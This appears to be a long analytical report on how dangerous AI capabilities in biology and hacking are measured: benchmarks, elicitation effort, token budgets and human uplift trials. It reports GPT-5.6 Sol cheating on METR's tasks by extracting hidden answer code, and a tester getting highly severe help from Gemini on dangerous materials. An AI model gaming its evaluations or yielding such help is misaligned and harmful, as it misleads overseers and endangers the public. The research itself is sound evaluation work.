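Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, tested newer models on much simpler material. Richter, who works alone at Binghamton University, wrote 73 harmless science questions, worded as a beginner would ask them, and gave them to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. He gave Meta's Muse Spark a set of 21. He measured "operational intelligence" by counting the numbers in each answer, such as times, temperatures and volumes.

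Gemini had the highest count on 78 percent of the questions. ChatGPT gave no countable figures on more than half of them. Claude wrote the shortest answers and refused three harmless questions. Muse Spark had a higher count than Gemini on 13 of its 21 questions.

This is a poor measure of capability. Richter counted a value again each time it was repeated or converted to another unit, and he did not score accuracy, so a long, wrong answer could outscore a short, correct one. His questions also never asked for numbers. Claude's low score probably reflects how it writes more than how much biology it knows.

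In a second set of questions, eleven hinted at bad intent. According to Richter's notes, Gemini missed the hint or gave too much detail in eight of these, Muse Spark in six, and ChatGPT and Claude in two each. He then held four conversations with Gemini about dangerous biological and chemical materials and rated the help he got as highly severe in two, one of which took place on a Google search page that requires no login. He withheld the dangerous details and had Gemini's browser agent confirm his claims with true-or-false answers. This is weak confirmation because the agent is part of the product whose judgment he was criticising.

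Google DeepMind had placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also said the model had reached the earlier alert threshold, and it deployed precautionary mitigations, according to *BioTIER* (2026). Richter's counts can't contradict that rating. His four conversations, if he described them accurately, are evidence about Gemini's safeguards, though he acknowledged that some of the information was already easy to find.

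### What a high score can prove

Ho and Berg's review, published by the research institute Epoch AI two months after the VCT, is the most careful reply to the biology findings. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common benchmarks, all but the VCT were already largely saturated, with models so close to the maximum that their scores barely distinguished them.

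They considered the VCT much more informative than the other two tests. One of those includes questions that ask the model to spot errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. They still doubted that uplift could be inferred from VCT results because the test, like others of its kind, does not account for hands-on skill or laboratory access. But they did not consider these gaps decisive, since virologists do not seem to treat hands-on skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

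They concluded that existing evaluations make it plausible that models can help amateurs develop biological weapons, but don't give strong evidence that they can. Later writers have been similarly cautious. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the gap between o3 and the experts informative but warns about the benchmark's limitations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), by the model's developer, states that the VCT measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The developer also ran only the text questions, so its results aren't directly comparable with o3's 43.8 percent.

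Evidence that a danger is merely plausible undermines a developer's determination more if the developer had to rule the danger out. Under the policy it followed in May 2025, Anthropic could avoid stronger safeguards only by arguing that a model was well short of the threshold. It decided that it could not clearly rule out the danger for Claude Opus 4, so it activated ASL-3, which Ho and Berg thought largely justified. OpenAI had determined that o3 did not reach High, and it could accept every number in the VCT paper and still say so. The same score would therefore have been a bigger problem for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

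Vague thresholds make the comparison harder still. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic concedes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that "many models already" give significant help towards novel weapons if the wording of its upper threshold is taken "at face value". A benchmark can't show that a model has crossed a threshold if the developer doesn't interpret that threshold literally.

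### GPT-6 Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about a score on ARC-AGI-3 that looked too high. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A model scores well if it finishes the levels in few actions compared with people.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the harness, or scaffold, around the model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, used a harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that preserved the reasoning and one that summarised the older material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

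When Astra came out in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent at best on the standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Astra reached 99.9 percent on a second harness that used OpenAI's context management, and that run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the standard harness. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent on the second harness.

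OpenAI's claim was true of Astra with those settings on. ARC Prize measured the 99.9 percent itself, and any customer can use the same features. The launch table was more misleading, because it put Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed the different settings in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the mismatched figures.

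The comparison with rivals has the same weakness. OpenAI listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent, but TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. OpenAI also changed five figures in its launch post after publication, according to TNW's summary of a Fortune investigation, so anyone disputing a claim needs a dated copy of the post. The company faced a similar complaint in 2025, when o3 scored lower on the FrontierMath benchmark than OpenAI had announced.

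The standard harness is better for comparing developers but would be worse for judging safety, because an attacker can turn on the same settings as any other customer.

### Small models and the Mythos vulnerabilities

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. It showcased several bugs that Mythos had found. AISLE, a security firm, tested small, cheap models with published weights on some of those bugs. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the small models "recovered much of the same analysis". According to the excerpt in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, all eight detected Anthropic's featured flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and the smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

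The main objection is that AISLE had "isolated the relevant code" first. Mythos had to find the bugs in large programs, whereas the small models received the faulty section, often with a hint about the kind of error to look for. AISLE disclosed this, but a reader in the online discussion of *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* still found the presentation somewhat misleading. Another reader took AISLE to mean that Mythos also works inside software that narrows the search and supplies such hints. That would be a fair defence if AISLE had run the small models through such software from start to finish in this test.

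False alarms make the problem worse. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 12 false positives out of 18 in AISLE's results, alongside 18 correct detections out of 18. At that rate, a model searching a whole operating system would give its user an overwhelming number of false alarms. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* also reports that one model that had handled the FreeBSD flaw judged a vulnerable piece of OpenBSD, a related system, to be safe.

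AISLE also has a commercial interest in the answer. It has its own system for finding vulnerabilities, and Fort's article argues that a company's advantage lies in the system built around a model. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay assessing the sceptics' arguments, he said that AISLE's system matches and sometimes surpasses Mythos. He may be right, but the small-model test does little to support that claim about AISLE's product.

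Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that Mythos's abilities are real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that the number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Some of that increase could have come from people searching harder or using other models. Mozilla, one of the partners with access, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers.

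### Whether safeguards came too late

A developer that underrates a model leaves the public without the promised protection until it corrects the rating. A developer that overrates one may spend money on unnecessary filters and block legitimate research, but it hasn't left a dangerous model unprotected. The timing question therefore applies to the biology findings but not to the disputes over Astra and Mythos. OpenAI rated Astra Critical because of its hacking ability, so a lower score on puzzle games doesn't affect the rating. If AISLE were right about Mythos, Anthropic might have restricted the model for little benefit. The concern would then be the small models, which anyone can already download.

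In biology, the possible delay between capability and safeguards is long. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections came 15 months later, and seven months after its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed that level. But no company had made that level the trigger for stronger safeguards, and the VCT did not test novices. A critic would also have to show that the existing protections were too weak, which is harder for o3, with its new biological filters, than for a model released without any. Llama 3.1 405B is the hardest case to fix, because Meta can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

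## How testing effort changes the capability that is found

The benchmark scores in these disputes depend on the tester as well as the model. A tester who gives a model a vague prompt, no tools and one short attempt will usually find less ability than someone who works with the model for a month. Because of this elicitation gap, a developer can miss a danger before release, and an outsider can conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

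### What raises a score

Improving the prompt takes the least effort. A model may fail because it misread the task or gave its answer in a form the grader didn't accept, and clearer instructions can fix both problems. Tools let the model do things that text alone doesn't allow, such as running code or examining a program as it crashes. Extra attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. A larger computing budget, usually counted in tokens, lets the model check its work and recover from mistakes within a single attempt.

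Testers with enough access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This can bring out skills that prompts don't reach. It can also remove refusals, which can make a large difference to a score. GPT-5.4 scored 65 percent on one of OpenAI's biology tests, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 83.8 percent, above the indicative threshold of 80 percent. The model's real ability was probably in between, since it would have got some of those questions wrong.

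Expert time makes every other kind of effort more effective. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faults in how models used their tools. Each of these looks like a lack of ability in an automated score. An expert who reads the transcripts can repair the tool and run the test again. UK AISI also warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether someone could engineer the model to solve more tasks.

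### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 8 percent of its attempts, so that it fails 92 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

More generally, a model with a chance p of succeeding in one attempt has a chance 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of succeeding at least once in k attempts. If a developer had set its threshold at 50 percent, a tester who allowed one attempt would report that the model was far below the threshold, while a tester who allowed nine or more would report that the same model had crossed it.

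The calculation assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. In hacking this is often easy, because the attacker can see whether they got into the machine. Ten suggested fixes for a failed biology experiment are much less useful than ten hacking attempts, even if one fix is right, because a person may have to try each in a laboratory.

In Irregular's invited test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, or 64 percent, but its average success rate was only 28 percent. OpenAI also scores its own hacking benchmarks by different rules. For one, it combines everything a model achieved over five attempts, and for another, it reports the success rate of a single attempt.

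But attempts often aren't independent. If 8 percent is an average over a hundred tasks, the model might solve the same eight every time and never solve the other 92. Ten attempts at each task would then still give 8 percent. If it solved 20 of the tasks 40 percent of the time and the rest never, ten attempts would give about 20 percent. Applying the formula to an average overstates the gain whenever some tasks are harder than others. It can also overstate the gain on a single task, if a broken tool or a persistent misunderstanding spoils every attempt.

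Letting a model see its earlier failures can also help, because it can then try something else. In the UK AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six OpenAI and Anthropic models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, resubmission added 9.3 percentage points without feedback and 25.2 points when the testers told the models whether each answer was right. The larger gain is relevant to some dangers and not others, because an attacker trying to break into a computer gets that sort of feedback from the computer, but an amateur biologist mostly doesn't.

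The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. The short attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7 to 60.6 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, they raised it only from 67.3 to 70.1 percent, and on FrontierMath three of the newer models did worse with the short attempts. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, another analysis of long test runs, suggests that short attempts help less on some tasks because a given task tends to take a similar number of tokens each time a model solves it. Attempts much shorter than that will nearly always fail, however many the tester allows.

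### Naptime and the Palisade contests

Security researchers had found large elicitation gaps well before GPT-5.6. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether models can find and exploit memory errors in software. According to SC Media's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*, none of the models came close to passing.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software vulnerabilities, thought a model might do better if it could work as a human researcher does. Their framework, Naptime, gave it a code browser, a debugger and the ability to run Python, according to Cloud Wars. It also let the model reason at length, checked its results automatically and sampled several attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* quotes the researchers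 as saying they improved on the original results "by up to 20x".

The twentyfold gain is a maximum. A score can't exceed 100 percent, so a gain that large is possible only from a starting score of 5 percent or less, and the improvement must have been smaller wherever Meta had found more ability than that. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of repeated attempts. Still, anyone who had taken Meta's scores as a limit on what models could do would have been badly wrong.

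Palisade Research, an AI safety group, studied elicitation with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. For *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Palisade chose InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a practice site for high-school students, partly because earlier researchers had used it. Before the test, Palisade fixed technical problems in the software and dropped some unsolvable tasks, as Google DeepMind had also done. Changes like these can raise a score without better elicitation, because a broken task counts as a failure for every model. Anyone comparing two teams' results on InterCode-CTF therefore needs to know which tasks each team kept.

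The next year, Palisade asked the public to do the elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) argued that some earlier evaluations had "dramatically underestimated" what AI systems could do. Palisade opened AI tracks at two hacking contests and paid $7,500 in bounties. AI teams ranked in the top 5 percent at a contest with 400 teams and in the top 10 percent at one with 8,000. The paper also found that AI agents could reliably solve challenges that take a median human contestant up to an hour.

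The contest produced a lot of elicitation for the money, and a company's own testers would struggle to match its variety of approaches. But a contest ranking doesn't measure the elicitation gap. Palisade would have needed a second set of results from the same models, obtained with less effort, to measure that. Open contests also attract beginners, which makes a high ranking easier to get.

### Scores that rise with the budget

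By 2026, researchers were paying particular attention to the computing budget. In March, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests the institute had run with Irregular. Until about November 2025, a bigger budget had rarely changed the result, because models lost track of long tasks. Newer models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. In UK AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

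As an illustration, UK AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an attacker with a fairly small budget could afford several. Testing costs more because it involves many tasks, with several attempts at each.

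In the summer, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the same effect by task length. The institute estimated the longest hacking task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the best models could complete at least 80 percent of the time. That length was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts them off first. No model completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The Decoder reports that the best models were still improving on that simulation as the budget approached 100 million, although the network had no active defenders.

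The token budget also affects estimates of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. A developer that kept the same budget for every release would therefore probably miss more ability with each new model.

If the score is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is fine where spending hardly affects it, given a reasonable amount of spending, but that the metric should account for spending where extra spending brings large gains.

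The benefit of more tokens depends on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues found that going well beyond the usual published budget added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam. It added about as much on FrontierMath, though that result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gain was almost nothing on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. It was also tiny on SWE-Bench Pro, but testers already allow up to 16 million tokens there. Extra budget seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, tests with small budgets probably underestimate models more in cybersecurity than on written biology questions.

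OpenAI has adopted some of this thinking. Its GPT-5.6 system card plots many scores against reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks, or against the number of tokens the model writes. For one benchmark on writing exploits, it reports results with both a two-hour and a six-hour limit. In a test of how well the models could train other models, high reasoning effort sometimes lowered scores because the models focused too narrowly on the evaluation. A tester who used only the highest setting could have missed the models' best performance.

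OpenAI does not give a token count for the multi-day hacking test it used to rule out the Critical level, or a curve showing how performance changed with the token budget. It argues that Sol's main problem was poor judgment about which leads to pursue, rather than too little searching. If so, a larger budget would have helped less, but a curve would have been better evidence than this argument.

### Access to an unfiltered model

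Outside testers usually can't measure a model's ability as directly as its developer can, because they have to work with a model that refuses requests. OpenAI removed some of these obstacles for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It turned off its biological content filters and supplied a "railfree" variant of Sol, which had no trained tendency to refuse.

One SecureBio task was to get past the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. The railfree variant set a new record, reliably finding a method that was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. The launch candidate, which still had its trained refusals, declined the task outright even with the filters off. It also refused the highest-level planning steps in a protein design test.

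A university group with an ordinary account would probably have met the same refusals, and the filters as well. If it had scored the refusals as failures, it would have badly underestimated Sol's capability. Its result wouldn't have contradicted OpenAI's findings, because OpenAI and SecureBio had access to a version that would attempt the task.

Refusals mattered less for written questions. The launch candidate did better than any model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four question sets, and better than any human expert on all four. It scored about 54 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, close to the 55.5 percent that OpenAI got on its own set of SecureBio questions. The similar scores suggest that neither team missed much of the model's ability on this kind of question, though the two tests weren't fully independent. SecureBio chose its own methods, but OpenAI suggested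 ways to get the best performance from the model, advice that uninvited testers don't usually get.

Despite Sol's safeguards, outside testers could still learn something about its dangerous knowledge from the prompts it doesn't refuse. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested its refusals with a separate set of prompts. Sol refused 66 percent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent.

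Outsiders have more time than a company has before a launch, and money may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. UK AISI reported an average cost of $10 a run for its own tests, and at that rate a full evaluation would cost roughly $5,000 per model. In the same analysis, 20 runs with a limit of 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, so a cheap test can rank models even if it can't find their limits.

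### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring method can matter as much as the testing effort. UK AISI, which helped lead a 2025 exercise with other governments' institutes in testing AI agents, cited an earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

METR (2026), in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, defined the cheating that had left it without a robust estimate as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. Besides counting the cheating as failure or as success, METR tried leaving it out when it estimated the length of task that Sol completes half the time:

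| How METR treated cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules is satisfactory. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

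The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same test runs. In UK AISI's hacking tests, a budget 20 times larger made the estimated task length about seven times longer. The comparison is rough because the two institutions used different tasks and success rates, but it suggests that a scoring rule can matter more than a large increase in computing power.

Elicitation and scoring also overlap, because METR thinks the prompt and the task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. In July, UK AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a hacking test, it may be unclear whether a cheat should count as a failure, since a model that breaks into the test's own software has shown some of the ability the test is meant to measure.

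OpenAI gave METR better access this time, with a railfree version of Sol and the model's raw reasoning. But METR still had to rely on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was below the Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR's agreement with OpenAI on this point is therefore weaker evidence than an independent measurement would have been. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says OpenAI's review didn't change any of its conclusions.

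### What successes and failures can prove

If an outside tester gets a model to complete a dangerous task, the model can do it, even if the developer found otherwise. The tester first has to rule out cheating, grading errors and answers memorised in training. The result is then a lower bound on the model's ability, because a more skilful tester might get it to do more. Reported success rates also depend on how many attempts the tester allows. A developer that reports 8 percent for a single attempt and an outsider who reports 57 percent for at least one success in ten attempts may both be right. The more useful figure is the one based on a number of attempts closer to what a real attacker could make.

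A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability until the tester has ruled out other explanations. If an unfiltered model keeps failing, extra tokens have stopped helping, and an expert has found nothing wrong in the transcripts, the model probably lacks the ability, at least with those tools. McFadyen and colleagues caution that different software or a different way of using the token budget might still raise a score that has stopped rising.

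A developer's statement that a model has not reached a threshold has the same weakness, because it usually depends on the model having failed a test. OpenAI had better access to Sol than almost any outsider, so Sol's failures in OpenAI's tests are more informative, but nobody outside the company can judge how much more without knowing the number of attempts, the budget, the tools and the version of the model. UK AISI has called for testers to disclose the limits they set on time, tokens and cost.

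## Trials that measure how much models help people

A benchmark score describes what a model does by itself, however well testers elicit its abilities. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns what a novice could do with the model, and a novice may ask the wrong question, miss a mistake in the answer or contaminate the sample. An uplift trial measures people's results. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, then give everyone the same work. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able at the start, so the difference in their results estimates the uplift. Unlike a benchmark, the trial also shows how much people can do without a model.

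### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, and then 77 people were randomly assigned to the model group and 76 to the internet group. The model group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off.

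Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three.

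The model group did better on most of the other measures, including the success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with a model and 55.3 percent without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also reached that goal about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

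Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial was not entirely independent of the developers. Anthropic co-sponsored it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a representative on the advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

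### What the wide interval permits

Nine successes are too few for a useful comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without a model and 40 percent with one. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. If their statistical assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. Access could therefore cut a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or raise it to more than two and a half times what it would be without a language model.

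For the three central tasks together, the models multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6 percent, so the interval corresponds to rates from about 4.5 percent to 15.5 percent with the models. The models might therefore have reduced the success rate by almost a third, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

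Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair if a large effect means a fivefold increase, but not if it means a doubling. OpenAI's definition of High doesn't specify which multiple would count.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts that relate such a multiple to actual danger. Its forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The pooled estimate suggests that the mid-2025 models gave much less uplift than that. But these forecasts are opinions about a hypothetical result, and the same exercise shows that such opinions can be unreliable. The experts and superforecasters (people with a strong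 record of predicting events) had expected 27 percent of the model group to complete the central tasks.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The low success rates could mean that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another explanation for part of the result. Their team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

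In the DNA task, participants first had to choose materials and a method, which takes no laboratory skill. According to the original count, 56 people in the model group requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, a 21 percent success rate that made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using a combination that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on work was 41 percent.

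The 41 percent may be too high for novices in general, since the people who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think future trials might find more uplift. That is plausible, though better answers to old questions don't show that a new group of novices would do better.

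### Novices working at a computer

Trials that involve only computer work have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of questions and tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. With models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent.

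Accuracy rose about three and a half times, which is a large gain. The researchers describe it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

On the virology test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without. Experts without models scored 22.2 percent, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. On the longest task, participants did no better with models, averaging 53.4 percent with them and 58.2 percent without. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, which probably provided much of the help a model would have offered.

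The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, compared with 25.3 percent for novices with models. People could therefore benefit more from the same models by learning to use them better or by trusting them more.

The comparison is less reliable than Active Site's because not all the assignments were random. Ten participants answered the written questions, which made up six of the eight sets, and alternated between working with and without models.

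Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but the evidence for this is thin. The figure comes from a language model's labels of the notes people wrote after each task, not from direct questions about safeguards. Someone who met a refusal and switched to another model might not have mentioned it. Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems, which developers may not want to block. When the researchers ran four models on their own on the longest task, two refused most or all of it.

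### Anthropic's acquisition trials

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors.

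The trial is Anthropic's evidence about its own product, and outsiders can't repeat it without an unfiltered Claude. But the result helped commit Anthropic to stronger safeguards, so the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies, because a written plan doesn't show whether anyone could get the materials or do the work.

Earlier planning trials had found much less uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists a RAND exercise with 45 people and an OpenAI one with 100, neither of which found a statistically significant effect. Anthropic attributes the difference to large improvements in models between late 2023 and mid-2025. Refusals may also have contributed, since RAND's participants had trouble with them and Anthropic's did not.

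The results conflict less when separated by type of work and model date. Early models made little measurable difference to written work, while mid-2025 models made a large one. No laboratory trial has found a significant uplift on its main measure. Romero-Severson and colleagues found none among ten novices in 2025, and Anthropic found none in 2024 among eight people doing fairly basic work. Even the internet group did surprisingly well in Anthropic's pilot, which suggests that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many experts assume, at least for simple procedures.

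### Old models, novices and harmless tasks

Laboratory trials are slow. In a February note on lessons from the Active Site trial, METR (2026) says the trial took a four-person team more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The time is a bigger problem than the cost, since one well-known biology benchmark cost even more, an estimated $2.9 million. The participants finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the best laboratory evidence concerned models about a year old.

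The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who have less to learn from a model but are better at asking questions and noticing bad advice. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on planning tasks. They earned 64 percent of the available points with a model and 37 percent without, although none of the plans seemed fully workable. As of mid-2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists.

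Using harmless tasks could bias the results in either direction. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to arrange everything and make the steps fit together. But participants worked alone for four hours a day and could not study at home, while a determined attacker could find collaborators and take longer than eight weeks.

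### Whether "cannot rule out" can be wrong

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it said that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. That was a claim about the limits of Anthropic's own evidence, and Active Site's trial, which included Opus 4, doesn't disprove it. The success rates were 5.2 and 6.6 percent, but the trial was inconclusive because the data are also consistent with the models having more than doubled a novice's chances.

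The same trial included OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had determined was below High. The result fits that determination too, but only weakly, for the same reason. Participants could also switch freely between models, so the trial can't show how much any one of them helped.

A sceptic could object that no result would ever count against a statement like Anthropic's, and that a company could say the same about any model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* makes a related argument, that policy should rest on more precise accounts of the danger and more rigorous tests. The paper is right that a precaution needs some evidence behind it, and Anthropic had some from its acquisition trials. But the paper's own sceptical conclusion depends partly on small trials that found no significant effect, which is a poor basis for saying that there is none.

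A trial could also refute the statement in principle. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone and a model would double this to 13.2 percent, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If a trial of that size found almost no difference, Anthropic could hardly keep saying that it couldn't rule out a doubling, at least for those models and tasks. At Active Site's cost per participant, the trial would cost nearly $9 million, which the largest developers could easily afford.

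The delay is harder to overcome. By the time such a trial was published, the developer would probably have released a better model and could say that it couldn't rule out uplift from that one. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings on the 2026 models would give this reply some support. But a developer that always gave it would be treating its precaution as permanent. It could avoid this by stating in advance what result would lead it to relax its safeguards. OpenAI has partly done this by accepting that further laboratory studies might change its decision to treat GPT-5.6 as High in biology. To make that testable, it would have to say how small the uplift would need to be.

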